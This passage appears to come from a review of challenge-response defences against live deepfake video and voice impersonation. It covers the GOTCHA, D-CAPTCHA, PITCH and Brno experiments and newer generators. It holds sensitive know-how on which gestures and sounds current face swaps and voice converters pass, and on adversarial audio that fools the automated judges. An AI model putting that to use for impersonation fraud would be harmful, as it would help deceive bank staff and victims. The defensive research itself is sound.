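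GOTCHA sorts its challenges into four families. Head movement turns the face away from the frontal view found in most training pictures. Occlusion, with a hand, sunglasses or a surgical mask, mainly tests segmentation. Software without segmentation may paint the target's face over the hand or blend the mask into the skin.

In deformation challenges, the caller might press a finger into a cheek, stick out the tongue or pull a face. The landmarks describe such shapes poorly, and even a set of 468 points failed to capture a deep dent. Lighting challenges, such as a flashing light, disrupt the blending, which the impostor adjusted to suit the room at the start of the call. Most live swaps generate each frame separately or use no more than about ten previous frames, so the fake can flicker when an object passes quickly in front of the face.

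In a small side experiment, Mittal and colleagues trained four models, each on video of one person looking in a single direction, and a fifth on video covering all directions. Each of the four did well only near the direction it had seen, while the fifth did well everywhere. A head turn therefore tests how much footage of the target from different angles the impostor has, which could be plenty for a public figure.

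### Making 55,838 fakes from 409 recordings

For the main experiment, 47 people sat in front of a camera and performed eight challenges, as well as sitting naturally with no challenge. Mittal and colleagues then treated each person as a target and the other 46 as impostors, which gives 47 × 46 = 2,162 pairs. They ran the pairs through three generators:

- DeepFaceLab, a face swapper that they trained separately on each target's footage without challenges
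- FSGAN, a ready-made face swapper that needs no training on the target
- LIA, a ready-made reenactment tool

After losing some videos to errors, the researchers had 409 genuine videos and 55,838 fakes, or 56,247 in all. The experiment was smaller than that total suggests, because every fake recombines the same 409 recordings. Most participants were in their twenties.

The experiment ran the generators on recordings of cooperative people in good conditions, not with impostors on live calls, so it left out poor connections, dropped frames and impostors who try to talk their way out of a request. All the participants performed the same fixed actions. Mittal and colleagues recommend varying each request at random, for instance by having the caller copy an animated head, but they deliberately left this out of the data. They expected randomness to stop prepared responses but not to make the fakes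 look worse.

### How well people spotted the fakes

Mittal and colleagues recruited 60 people online, taught them what common deepfake flaws look like and kept the 43 who passed a short test. Each judge rated 45 videos from a set of 150. The set covered one challenge from each family and also included videos without a challenge. The researchers left out LIA's fakes because LIA failed most challenges so badly that they were too easy to spot. To make the task harder, they chose impostors who resembled their targets in sex, complexion and facial structure.

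Judges recorded whether the requested action appeared and how real the video looked. Let *C* be 1 if the action appeared and 0 if it didn't, and let *R* be the realism rating from 0 to 1. The degradation score of a video is the average over its judges of:

max(1 − *C*, 1 − *R*)

The formula scores each video by whichever failure is worse. If the caller's hand never appears, the score is 1 however good the face looks. If the hand appears and the judge rates the video 70% real, the score is 0.3.

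The score separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 88.6%. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Flagging videos that scored above 37% as fake gave the right answer 81.2% of the time.

Judges could often say why a video looked fake. In fakes with a covered or deformed face, they reported a vanishing object, such as a hand or finger, 46.8% of the time. A verifier who sees a caller's hand disappear behind the caller's own cheek can tell that something is wrong without a score.

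It is harder to tell how much of the 88.6% is due to the challenges, because there is no separate AUC for videos without one. A challenge raised the average score of DeepFaceLab's fakes by 25%, but it also raised the score of genuine videos by 12%. The score of FSGAN's fakes rose by only 6% because they already looked poor. The flashing light was particularly confusing and led judges to mistake some genuine people for fakes. The judges had also just learned what to look for, unlike a finance clerk on an ordinary call.

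### Compliance counted for more than realism

Mittal and colleagues automated the score with two kinds of software. A new model measured how much realism the fake lost compared with a genuine recording. Compliance detectors checked, for example, whether the visible area of the face shrank and grew as a hand covered it. As with the human score, only the worse of the two failures counted.

These are the results for DeepFaceLab, with the average for all three generators in the last column:

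| Challenge | Fakes that complied | Realism lost | Combined score | Combined score, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Head movement | 98% | 17% | 18% | 27% |
| Flashing light | 52% | 20% | 59% | 49% |
| Change of expression | 30% | 15% | 66% | 61% |
| Sunglasses | 52% | 12% | 53% | 68% |
| Tongue out | 20% | 16% | 82% | 82% |
| Surgical mask | 22% | 33% | 81% | 83% |
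| Finger on cheek | 20% | 24% | 83% | 83% |
| Hand over face | 11% | 12% | 89% | 91% |

When callers were asked to put a hand over the face, the fakes looked almost as realistic as they did with no challenge, so a detector that checked only for flaws in the picture would have missed most of them. They failed because the hand did not appear in the video. Head movement, which many commercial services ask for, was the weakest challenge on this measure, because nearly every fake showed the requested movement and looked only slightly worse.

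Averaged over eight challenges and three generators, 63% of the fakes failed to comply, and the average loss of realism was 19%. Mittal and colleagues therefore conclude that failure to comply contributed about three times as much to the score as loss of realism did. Part of that ratio comes from the scoring rule, which counts any failure to comply as 100% but a visible flaw as only a fraction of that. A human verifier might react as strongly to a face that smears for half a second as to a failure to comply.

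DeepFaceLab and LIA have exactly the same compliance rate for six of the eight challenges, which is hard to believe of such different programs and may be a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on these rates, because the ratio for FSGAN alone is nearly four to one.

The automated score reached an AUC of 80.1%. Two existing deepfake detectors scored 50.0% and 53.7% on the same kind of footage, which is close to chance. The comparison favors the new model, which was trained on DeepFaceLab fakes of 35 of the 47 people and on several of the same challenges. The older detectors had probably seen few faces with a hand or a mask in front of them. Their poor results still suggest that adding a challenge to a detector trained on ordinary footage may not be enough.

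A bigger obstacle to using this score on a real call is that it compares each fake with a genuine recording of the target performing the same challenge, which a bank would rarely have. Several of the compliance checks also need that recording. For sunglasses and masks, for example, the visible area of the face had to be within 1% of the area in the genuine video. A fake could fail this check even if a person could clearly see the sunglasses, so some of the low compliance rates may exaggerate how often fakes failed to show the action.

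### What callers are willing to do

A challenge is only useful if genuine callers are willing to do it. Mittal and colleagues asked 25 people how willingly they would perform each action to verify themselves in an online meeting. Participants were most willing to move their heads, followed by covering their faces with a hand, and least willing to stick out their tongues or sit in front of a flashing light. Covering the face with a hand is the most promising challenge because it was also the hardest to fake.

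The sample was small, at 25 people, and rather willing, since they had already volunteered to be filmed doing the challenges. The Homeland Security test of active liveness systems in 2025 had real users complete the whole process. Satisfaction was good for five of the six systems. Idemia's system had 93% satisfaction and took an average of 23 seconds per transaction, as Biometric Update reported. Identy.io did best, with 96.3% satisfaction and a little over 18 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

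These figures show that people don't mind a short check, but they are weak evidence about gestures, since Identy.io's product doesn't require any. The setting also matters, because an applicant opening a bank account expects some inconvenience, while an employee may feel unable to ask the chief financial officer to poke their own cheek.

### An adaptive attacker and four challenges in a row

The impostors in the main experiment made no special effort to beat the challenges. Mittal and colleagues therefore built a stronger version of DeepFaceLab. They trained it for about three weeks on much more varied pictures of each target and added a segmentation component made for that target. This version produced far fewer flaws on several individual challenges, particularly challenges that covered the face.

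Such an attack needs a lot of footage, so it mainly works with the faces of public figures and people who cooperate with the impostor. In a fraudulent job interview, for example, the person whose face appears may be an accomplice who supplies as much footage as the impostor needs. Code words and personal questions would fail too, because the accomplice can share the answers.

Mittal and colleagues responded by issuing four challenges in a row, one from each family. Judges saw the earlier responses alongside each new one. The human and automated degradation scores both rose with every challenge and ended close to 90%, above the 37% threshold from the main experiment. The researchers estimate that the whole sequence takes less than a minute.

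Using a sequence of challenges makes sense as long as they strain different parts of the software. An impostor who has fixed the segmentation, for example, may still have trouble with the flash. But a generator without these separate weaknesses would pass all four challenges.

The evidence for the sequence is thin, however. It comes from ten identities, and even if the judges had caught all ten, up to 26% of such fakes could still get through, at 95% confidence. All ten came from one attack design, built by the inventors of the defence. Their attacker didn't practise against the score or look for the weakest challenge and fix that first, as a determined attacker would.

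Mittal and colleagues also report the rising score only for fakes. Single challenges made genuine people look more suspicious too, and this could add up over a sequence. If each challenge wrongly flagged 5% of genuine callers, independently of the others, a rule that rejected anyone flagged at least once would turn away 19% of them after four:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

### Generators that GOTCHA left out

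The experiment covered only the kinds of generator that could run live at the time. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, often produce better images. Mittal and colleagues excluded them because none could yet combine high quality with the roughly 15 frames per second they considered necessary for a call.

That premise no longer holds. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model that animates a portrait live and runs 7 to 22 times faster than earlier ones. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live face-swapping model that produces about 21 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes.

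The newer model also works differently from those in GOTCHA. It generates several frames together and uses the last few it has produced as context, which should reduce flicker. It takes the impostor's whole face as input, and Luo and colleagues note that models of this type more faithfully preserve lighting and objects in front of the face, two things that GOTCHA's challenges exploited.

But its picture lags by 1.8 seconds, which people would notice in conversation, while an older swapper in the same comparison lagged by 0.05 seconds. The older swapper's output also looked more like the target, scoring 0.74 on a face-similarity measure against the newer model's 0.58. Luo and colleagues measured speed and picture quality on existing videos, so it is unknown how well the model would render a finger on the cheek during a call.

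At least one of GOTCHA's results already fails to hold for a current face swap, even one that doesn't use diffusion. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) found that this swap was harder to detect when the caller covered part of their face with a hand than when they sat still.

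## Spoken challenges on phone calls

The verifier on a phone call can't see the caller cover or turn their face, so any challenge has to be audible. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a suspicious caller to hum a tune, cough, or speak while clapping. Voice-conversion software of the time had been trained on ordinary speech and handled most other sounds badly. Their system, D-CAPTCHA, tests whether the caller can produce something, whereas an ordinary CAPTCHA tests whether a website visitor can recognise something, such as distorted letters.

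D-CAPTCHA and its 2024 successor, PITCH, predate today's speech models, so their error rates are out of date. The reasoning behind D-CAPTCHA's checks is more relevant today than its list of sounds.

### Four checks on one reply

The caller first says their name, which gives the system a sample of their voice. The system then picks a task at random, plays the instructions and sounds a tone. It checks the recorded reply for four things:

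- realism: whether the sound is free of the distortions typical of a fake
- task: whether the requested sound is there
- identity: whether the voice matches the sample from the start of the call
- time: whether the reply begins within about a second of the tone

The reply must pass all four, because each check blocks a different way around the others:

| Check left out | What would then pass |
|---|---|
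| Realism | A fake that hums the right tune in the right voice but is badly distorted |
| Task | Clean fake speech from a caller who ignores the request and keeps talking |
| Identity | An impostor who turns the software off and hums in their own voice |
| Time | A fake made with slower, better software that can't run live |

Unlike the automated score in the GOTCHA experiment, the identity check needs no genuine recording of the target, because it compares the caller only with their own earlier voice. But it can't catch an impostor who leaves the converter on throughout.

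Some tasks are less useful because an impostor could do them without the voice converter. Of the 28 tasks that Yasur and colleagues list, 13 produce sounds that carry little or no trace of the person making them, such as knocking or whistling. Asking the caller to talk while knocking makes the voice part of the test again, though an impostor might still add the knocking from a separate source.

### D-CAPTCHA's data and results

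Yasur and colleagues first had 41 volunteers rate five voice converters: AdaIN-VC, MediumVC, FragmentVC, StarGANv2-VC and ASSEM-VC. The volunteers heard 30 genuine clips and 60 fakes, all limited to telephone bandwidth. A fake counted as fooling a listener if it scored no more than one standard deviation below that listener's average for genuine clips. StarGANv2-VC did best, fooling listeners 46% of the time. If the ratings were normally distributed, about 84% of genuine clips would pass the same test, so even the best converter was noticeably worse than real speech.

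Only StarGANv2-VC went on to the main experiment. Twenty English speakers recorded 2,498 samples of ordinary speech and 3,317 attempts at nine tasks. The researchers used the converter to make 16,123 fake replies from those attempts.

The realism, task and identity checks were each set to flag 1% of genuine replies. Together, they judged 91% to 100% of replies correctly, depending on the task. The best passive detector, which used ordinary speech without a challenge, was right 71% of the time.

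Much of the improvement probably came from adding the task and identity checks, so that comparison doesn't show that the challenges made the fakes sound much worse. On realism alone, one of the better detectors had an AUC of 0.949 for ordinary speech, 0.978 for talking while clapping and 0.833 for coughing. Another fell from 0.952 to 0.538, close to chance, when the speaker clapped. The identity check was weak for humming and coughing, and the researchers didn't test the time check.

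### PITCH and its 20 challenges

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of challenges on a newer converter, FreeVC. Three of its five authors also worked on GOTCHA. The researchers recruited 100 people, half on computers and half on smartphones, who made 18,600 recordings. They then generated about 1.6 million fakes by treating each person as a target and the other 99 as impostors.

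The 20 challenges included whispering, singing, holding the nose, reading a foreign sentence and talking over music. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1:

degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *R*/5)]

*C* is 1 if the software detects the requested task and 0 if it doesn't. *W* is the share of word information lost, and *R* is the predicted sound quality on a five-point scale. The researchers flagged as fake any reply that scored above 0.25. Failing the task adds 0.33, which is enough by itself to get a reply flagged.

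This is a problem for honest callers who perform the task badly. Human evaluators checked recordings of the ten challenges the researchers kept, and found that the volunteers had done what was asked in about 92% of them. Software that classified the recordings the same way would flag the other 8% or so of genuine replies just because the task was done incorrectly.

PITCH also drops D-CAPTCHA's identity and time checks. Its researchers considered a reference recording of the target's voice impractical, but D-CAPTCHA had shown that a sample from earlier in the call could be used instead. Without a sample to compare, the software would pass an impostor who did the task in their own voice.

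The score separated fakes from genuine recordings with an AUC of 56% for ordinary speech and an average of 88.7% for the ten best challenges. The other ten challenges had an AUC of 70% or less or some other defect. For example, holding the nose was so awkward that speakers did it in only 43% of the checked recordings.

Six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks were ineffective against FreeVC. This shows how quickly a challenge can become outdated, although the two teams also scored replies differently. Clapping failed partly because the scoring software misclassified bursts of noise in the converted audio as claps.

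### Dividing the work between people and software

For the tests with human listeners, Mittal and colleagues chose fakes that had good sound quality and closely matched the target's voice. They mixed these with an equal number of genuine recordings. People working alone were right 72.6% of the time, averaged over the ten challenges and ordinary speech.

In the next test, 91 people first judged each recording and stated how confident they were. They then saw the software's verdict and could change their answer. This raised accuracy to 79.4%. Listeners switched to the correct answer 45.4% of the time when only the software was right, and to the wrong answer 29.8% of the time when only they had been right. Giving a reason for the verdict made no significant difference.

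Accuracy rose to 84.5% only when the software could overrule people, with the decision going to whichever was more confident. The software's confidence depended on how far its score was from the 0.25 threshold, and the researchers scaled it up because it was often lower than people's. At the setting they chose, people made 56% of the decisions and the software made 44%.

| Challenge | Software's AUC on all the fakes | People alone | People shown the verdict | Software can overrule |
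|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 52.2% | 66.7% | 88.4% |
| Talking over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| Foreign sentence | 97% | 58.5% | 71.3% | 85.4% |
| Whispering | 92% | 69.6% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| High pitch | 86% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Speaking softly | 71% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 66.5% |

The last three columns show accuracy on the harder selection of recordings. The software alone scored 87.7% on these, so involving people lowered accuracy by about three points. The researchers kept people in charge because software makes mistakes and a company can't retrieve a call after wrongly hanging up. That is a reasonable argument for human control, but the experiment doesn't show that people and software together detect more fakes than the software alone.

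The 88.4% for ordinary speech is also strange, because it is higher than the result for most of the challenges, even though the software was barely better than chance on ordinary speech in the full collection. The researchers don't explain the difference. Until someone does, the 84.5% average, which includes this figure, is weak evidence that challenges in particular help.

### Attacks on the automated judge

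A caller can pass an automated check either by producing a better imitation or by finding one that the software misjudges. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the second approach. They rebuilt D-CAPTCHA's detectors and task classifiers, since no public version existed, and made small changes to fake audio that were meant to be inaudible to people.

The altered audio fooled the deepfake detectors in 32.3% of attempts and the task classifiers in 31.3%. The researchers then retrained both on altered examples, which cut the rates to 2.3% and 0.6%.

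An evaluation of a challenge system therefore has to test attacks on the software that judges the responses, as well as attempts to perform the challenge. Even a task that no generator can perform offers little protection if an attacker can make the software register it as done.

The retraining worked against the kind of attack it was designed for. An adaptive attacker would study the repaired system and look for a different weakness, and the low rates don't show how that would turn out. Even against the original attack, 2.3% is a comfortable figure only if attempts are limited. In 30 independent attempts, the chance of fooling the detector at least once would be about 50%:

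1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

The attack might also do worse in practice. Nguyen-Le and colleagues didn't test it against the identity check or over a real phone line, where compression could remove the small changes.

### What speech models can do in 2025 and 2026

Most newer studies of whispers, laughs and coughs test text-to-speech systems, whereas a live impostor would more likely use voice conversion. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) notes that the techniques behind the two have converged and that some systems now do both. Progress in one will therefore probably reach the other, but a good laugh from a text-to-speech system doesn't prove that voice conversion can produce one during a live call.

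D-CAPTCHA's time check has lost most of its value. It forced attackers to use live converters, which at the time sounded worse than slower software. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a live converter that rivals slower systems in quality and can imitate voices it was not trained on. It needs about 0.06 seconds of computing per second of speech on a server processor, and its built-in delay is below the 40 to 60 milliseconds typical of comparable systems. *MeanVC* (2025) presents another lightweight converter that can imitate unfamiliar voices live.

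Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *WhispSynth* that open text-to-speech models are poor at **whispering**, often leaving traces of a normal pitched voice. They attribute this partly to training data and sound-generating components suited mainly to ordinary voiced speech.

This weakness may not last. Tan and colleagues observed that commercial services, including ElevenLabs, already produce natural-sounding whispers. When they tuned the open model CosyVoice3 on about 118 hours of synthetic whispers based on recordings of 479 people, its output sounded as natural as real whispering. Mittal and colleagues had argued that some audio challenge will always work because generators don't simulate the physics of the human voice. But for whispering, the obstacle seems to have been a shortage of suitable training data.

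**Laughing and coughing** are now among the easier non-speech sounds to generate. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 speech generators on 45 sounds. Laughs, coughs, sighs and breaths generally came out well. ElevenLabs did best, averaging 3.92 out of 5 in English for how natural and effective its sounds were, but it supported only 12 of the 45. Coughing was already a poor challenge in PITCH, with an AUC of 54%. Much of the original reason for using laughter as a challenge is gone too, although nobody in these studies tested it on a live impersonation call.

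The hardest sounds were quiet ones made with the mouth, such as lip smacks and "tsk", and long ones such as sobbing. Neither kind is very practical as a challenge, because a phone's noise suppression could easily remove a lip smack, and most bank customers will not make a sobbing sound when asked.

Checking the caller's response automatically is also difficult. In *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2026), software had to find 16 kinds of non-speech sound in recordings and place them correctly in the transcript. The best system scored 66 out of 100, and systems persistently struggled with breaths and gasps. Confirming one requested sound should be easier, but a check that often misses a real gasp would reject honest callers. Matching such sounds to a person is still a research problem, according to *Speaker Identity in Non-Verbal Vocalizations* (2026), so D-CAPTCHA's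 identity check remains doubtful for a cough or a laugh.

Singing was already a borderline challenge in PITCH, with an AUC of 70%. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers 33 systems, the best of which sounded as much like the target singer as genuine recordings did. They still struggled with breathy singing, vibrato and slides between notes. But a verifier can't reasonably expect good vibrato from an ordinary customer, so singing a simple tune is no longer a reliable challenge.

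Interruption remains untested. PITCH lists a sudden command to stop speaking as a possible challenge, because a fake might react too slowly. With puppeteered impersonation, a human hears the command and stops, so only the converter's delay could reveal the fake. If that delay is a few dozen milliseconds, a listener is unlikely to notice it among the ordinary delays of a phone call.

The two most effective challenges in PITCH, talking over instrumental music and cupping a hand over the mouth, have also not been tested against current converters. The compliance software detected no music in about 96% of the fakes, presumably because the converter kept only the voice. But Mittal and colleagues tested music only in recordings made on computers, not over real calls. Many calling apps suppress background sound, so an honest caller's music could disappear too.

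## The Brno test of challenges against current face swaps

Video challenges have been tested more recently than spoken ones. In 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology published an experiment in which volunteers used live face swaps while trying to complete a series of random gestures. GOTCHA had applied face swaps to recordings, using generators from around 2022. The Brno test is small, and the researchers call it a proof of concept, but it measured how detectable the fakes were during each kind of gesture and how long callers took.

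### 108 live sessions

Six volunteers took part, three men and three women aged 24 to 51, all from the same broad ethnic group. Each recorded six sessions as themselves and 12 as an impostor, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive, which needs a model trained in advance on the target, and half used FaceFusion, which works from a few photos. The volunteers impersonated 24 people in all. The researchers matched each target to the volunteer's sex and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either is the most likely thing to spoil a swap. The fakes entered the system through a virtual camera, so these were injection attacks.

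Every session began with two seconds of sitting still. The system then prompted the user for five to nine gestures, usually six, in random order. Some were poses, such as turning the head, or expressions, such as smiling. Others involved covering an eye, the nose or the mouth with a hand, or combining two actions, such as covering the mouth while turning left.

A passive detector called UCF scored the frames for signs of manipulation. It had not been trained on either tool's output, just as a bank's detector would not have been trained on the output of a new generator. The complete system also had a second detector, tracked whether the face still belonged to the same person, and required callers to finish each gesture in time, but the researchers used only UCF's raw score to compare gestures.

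### Sitting still and performing gestures

UCF separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while callers sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its score over all the gestures in a session. The 72 attacks and 36 genuine sessions form 2,592 pairs with one of each. UCF ranked about 316 of these pairs in the wrong order when callers sat still and about 31 when its score was averaged over the gestures. The gesture AUC barely changed when the researchers counted only the first five gestures (0.987) or left out any one volunteer (0.983 to 0.998).

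It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the gestures themselves, because they also gave the detector much more video than the two seconds of sitting still, and averaging over more video reduces noise. No single kind of gesture had an AUC above 0.943 against either tool, so averaging must account for part of the rise to 0.988.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose the system had collected *k* still clips instead, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of *ρ* between clips from the same session. Then:

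AUC over *k* clips = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of one clip) × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.878, six uncorrelated clips would reach about 0.998, higher than the gestures did. With a correlation of 0.5, they would reach only about 0.94, and the gestures would account for the rest of the improvement.

A control in which callers sat still for as long as the gestures took would settle this, but the experiment didn't include one. Several attacks that looked genuine at rest did score higher once the gestures began. That is weak evidence, because an attack with an unusually low score on a short clip would tend to score higher on any second clip. *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests*, Drtil's earlier paper on the same system, also reports that the passive score visibly climbed during gestures, but gives no figures. The question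 matters to a bank because customers would probably rather look at a camera for half a minute than perform six gestures.

### Results for each kind of gesture

The next comparison is between single gesture windows and sitting still, with 95% confidence intervals for the change:

| Request | AUC, DeepFaceLive | Change from sitting still | AUC, FaceFusion | Change from sitting still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
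| Sit still | 0.847 | | 0.910 | |
| Expression | 0.871 | +0.024 (−0.079 to +0.097) | 0.924 | +0.015 (−0.054 to +0.094) |
| Pose | 0.927 | +0.080 (−0.013 to +0.166) | 0.943 | +0.033 (−0.036 to +0.083) |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | +0.035 (−0.051 to +0.085) | 0.840 | −0.069 (−0.180 to −0.017) |
| Two actions combined | 0.932 | +0.085 (−0.002 to +0.185) | 0.867 | −0.043 (−0.142 to +0.024) |

Poses did well against both tools and combined actions did well against DeepFaceLive, but the intervals for these results all include zero. Expressions made little difference. The only interval that excludes zero is for covering the face against FaceFusion, which made the fake harder to detect.

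Even that result could be chance. If no gesture had any effect and the eight comparisons were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The comparisons share volunteers and baselines, so they aren't independent, and this is only a rough guide. The researchers didn't adjust for the number of comparisons and describe the finding as exploratory.

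### Why covering the face may have backfired

FaceFusion has an optional segmentation component that excludes hands and other objects from the area it redraws. The verifier then sees the impostor's real hand, without the smearing or vanishing fingers that revealed older fakes. Results for combined actions, some of which also cover the face, shifted in the same direction against FaceFusion, though less clearly.

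The experiment can't prove that this component was the cause, because the researchers always ran FaceFusion with it on and had no matching sessions with it off. Comparing FaceFusion with DeepFaceLive can't isolate the component's effect either, since the two tools also produce the face differently.

The detector might also be at fault. In *Spotting tell-tale visual artifacts in face swapping videos*, Ziglio, Pasquini and Ranise (2025) trained five detectors on GOTCHA's videos of covered faces. All five were more than 99% accurate on new people from the same collection. On covered faces from a new collection, made with seven volunteers and three other face-swapping programs, accuracy averaged over genuine and fake frames fell to between 51% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

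Part of that drop came from where the threshold was set, because three of the detectors still ranked fakes above genuine frames fairly well. But Ziglio and colleagues also found that most detectors did about as well on covered faces from the same collection even when they were trained only on uncovered ones. The detectors had apparently learned little about the flaws around a hand, even when their training videos were full of them.

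If UCF has the same blind spot, a hand may hide part of the fake face that UCF would otherwise examine. But that should also have lowered the AUC for DeepFaceLive, which rose slightly. FaceFusion's component is therefore the more likely explanation, though with six volunteers the difference between the tools is weak evidence.

This result is a problem for anyone who chooses challenges by intuition. The version of the system that Drtil described gave more weight to covering the face with a hand than to a small change of expression, on the reasoning that harder actions should count for more. Against FaceFusion, that rule would favour the hand gesture, although it was the less useful of the two.

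### How far the result contradicts GOTCHA

Covering the face with a hand was the strongest challenge in GOTCHA, but newer tools may have overturned that ranking. The improved face swap that Mittal and colleagues built themselves supports this, because it also had a segmentation component and handled covered faces much better.

But the two experiments measured different things. Covering the face did so well in GOTCHA mainly because the hand often failed to appear. UCF's score measures only signs of manipulation, so it is closer to GOTCHA's realism measure, on which a hand never made much difference.

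The Brno researchers also kept only sessions in which the caller completed every gesture in time, so a fake whose hand kept vanishing could have timed out and been excluded. The experiments also used different people and tools, and only the Brno attacks were live. The comparison therefore suggests that the challenge has weakened but does not measure by how much.

Covering the face has become popular advice. A widely shared clip showed a scammer failing the "three-finger test", in which the caller has to hold three fingers in front of their face, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?*. Huntress' *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test* recommends teaching it to finance and recruitment staff but warns them not to expect it to work forever. This is sensible advice, because fingers that dissolve into a cheek are still a good reason to end the call, but passing the test is not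 enough to justify sending money.

### Response times

The system also measured the time from the end of one gesture until the software accepted the next. The median was 3.1 seconds for genuine users, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. These times aren't directly comparable with the one-second limit that Yasur and colleagues proposed for spoken replies, because the gesture times include completing the gesture as well as starting it.

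All six volunteers were slower with a face swap, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds. If the swaps made no difference, the chance of all six differences going the same way would be about 3%. But a verifier who doesn't know the caller can't compare them with their own normal speed. Across different people, the times with and without a swap overlapped considerably. The average time per session separated attacks from genuine users with an AUC of only 0.732, and the time for a single gesture did so with an AUC of 0.653.

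Timing worked best for detecting impostors when they had to cover their face, with an AUC of 0.800. This gesture slowed them most noticeably but also weakened UCF against FaceFusion, so a system that used both timing and UCF could recover some of the lost detection performance.

These times include software delays as well as human reaction time. The face-swap software and virtual camera added delay to the attacks, while the genuine sessions used neither. A faster computer might shrink the gap, and a background filter might make an honest user look slower. Gesture-recognition software may also take longer when the swap distorts the face or hand, though the experiment didn't measure this separately.

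Another problem is that Firc and colleagues excluded timed-out sessions and didn't record how many there were. Drtil gave callers ten seconds for each gesture and failed the whole session if they ran out of time. If most of the excluded sessions were attacks, the real difference in speed is larger than the reported one, but if genuine users often timed out, it could be smaller.

### Two missed attacks and four rejected users

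The complete system judged 102 of the 108 sessions correctly (94.4%). It missed two of 72 attacks, an APCER of 2.8%, and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%.

The APCER pools both tools, and the researchers don't break the errors down by tool. Under the ISO/IEC rule of reporting each attack species separately, the worse rate would be 2.8% if each tool got through once, or 5.6% if one tool got through twice.

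The BPCER is high for a product that honest customers would have to use, and the design may explain why. One highly suspicious moment is enough to fail a session, so a false alarm in 2% of gestures would reject about 11% of genuine users over six gestures. The researchers also set the thresholds using recordings of only one person. They discarded timeouts too, and every genuine user who ran out of time would have been another wrong rejection.

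With so few errors, the rates are very uncertain. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which remains usable when an error rate is close to zero:

| Rate | Errors | 95% interval, sessions independent | 95% interval, correlation of 0.2 within each volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| APCER | 2 of 72 | 0.8% to 9.6% | 0.3% to 19% |
| BPCER | 4 of 36 | 4.4% to 25% | 3.1% to 33% |

The first set of intervals is too narrow because the sessions came from only six people. If one volunteer's beard or glasses confuse the detector, all of that person's sessions are affected. All four rejections could have come from the same volunteer, which would suggest a problem with one face in six rather than with one session in nine.

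The last column corrects for this with the method used for repeated photos in a liveness test. At a correlation of 0.2, the 72 attacks are as informative as about 22 independent ones, and the 36 genuine sessions are as informative as 18 independent ones. The correlation is an assumption, because the study doesn't report errors by volunteer. The attacks may be even less informative, since the volunteers also impersonated the same targets repeatedly.

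For their AUC intervals, Firc and colleagues resampled whole volunteers instead of individual sessions. This is the right approach, but six volunteers are too few for it. The 2,000 resamples could include only 462 different combinations of these people, and none could include a kind of face that all six lack. In simulations of a different statistic, *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024) found that with 15 groups, 95% intervals from a similar method contained the true value slightly less than 90% of the time. It cites advice that 20 to 50 groups may be necessary.

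Results close to a perfect score make this worse. Fogliato, Patil and Perona found in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when error rates are close to zero. They recommend Wilson's method, adjusted for repeated use of the same people. An AUC of 0.988 is also close to its limit, so its reported interval of 0.966 to 1.000 is probably too narrow.

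Recording more sessions with the same volunteers would help surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.2, six people can never provide more information than 30 independent sessions, however often they return:

6 / 0.2 = 30

Thirty-six volunteers who each recorded one genuine session would tell the researchers more about the BPCER than these six ever could.

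## Wan-Streamer and other fully generated callers

In the GOTCHA and Brno experiments, a person performed each gesture and software changed how that person looked. Several generators from 2026 can instead create the entire caller, and some take in the other party's picture as well as their voice. The main example is Wan-Streamer, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Huang, Wu and colleagues described its first version in *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (June 2026). They had digital assistants and entertainment in mind, so they measured how quickly it responds, not how well it could impersonate someone.

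### How Wan-Streamer produces a caller

An animated assistant is usually a chain of programs. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, a speech generator reads it aloud, and an animation program moves a face to match. Each program waits for the one before it, and errors build up. Wan-Streamer replaces the chain with a single Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which handles text, sound and video as one continuous sequence.

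A model that generates a caller live has to produce the video in pieces. A conventional video diffusion model removes noise from a whole clip at once, so no frame is ready until they all are. A streaming, or autoregressive, model generates a fraction of a second at a time and bases each piece on what came before.

Each piece also has to be generated quickly, which is the purpose of distillation. Developers take a slow "teacher" model that removes noise in many small steps and train a "student" model to get similar results in a few steps. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related system slowed from about 27 frames per second to 1.3 without distillation.

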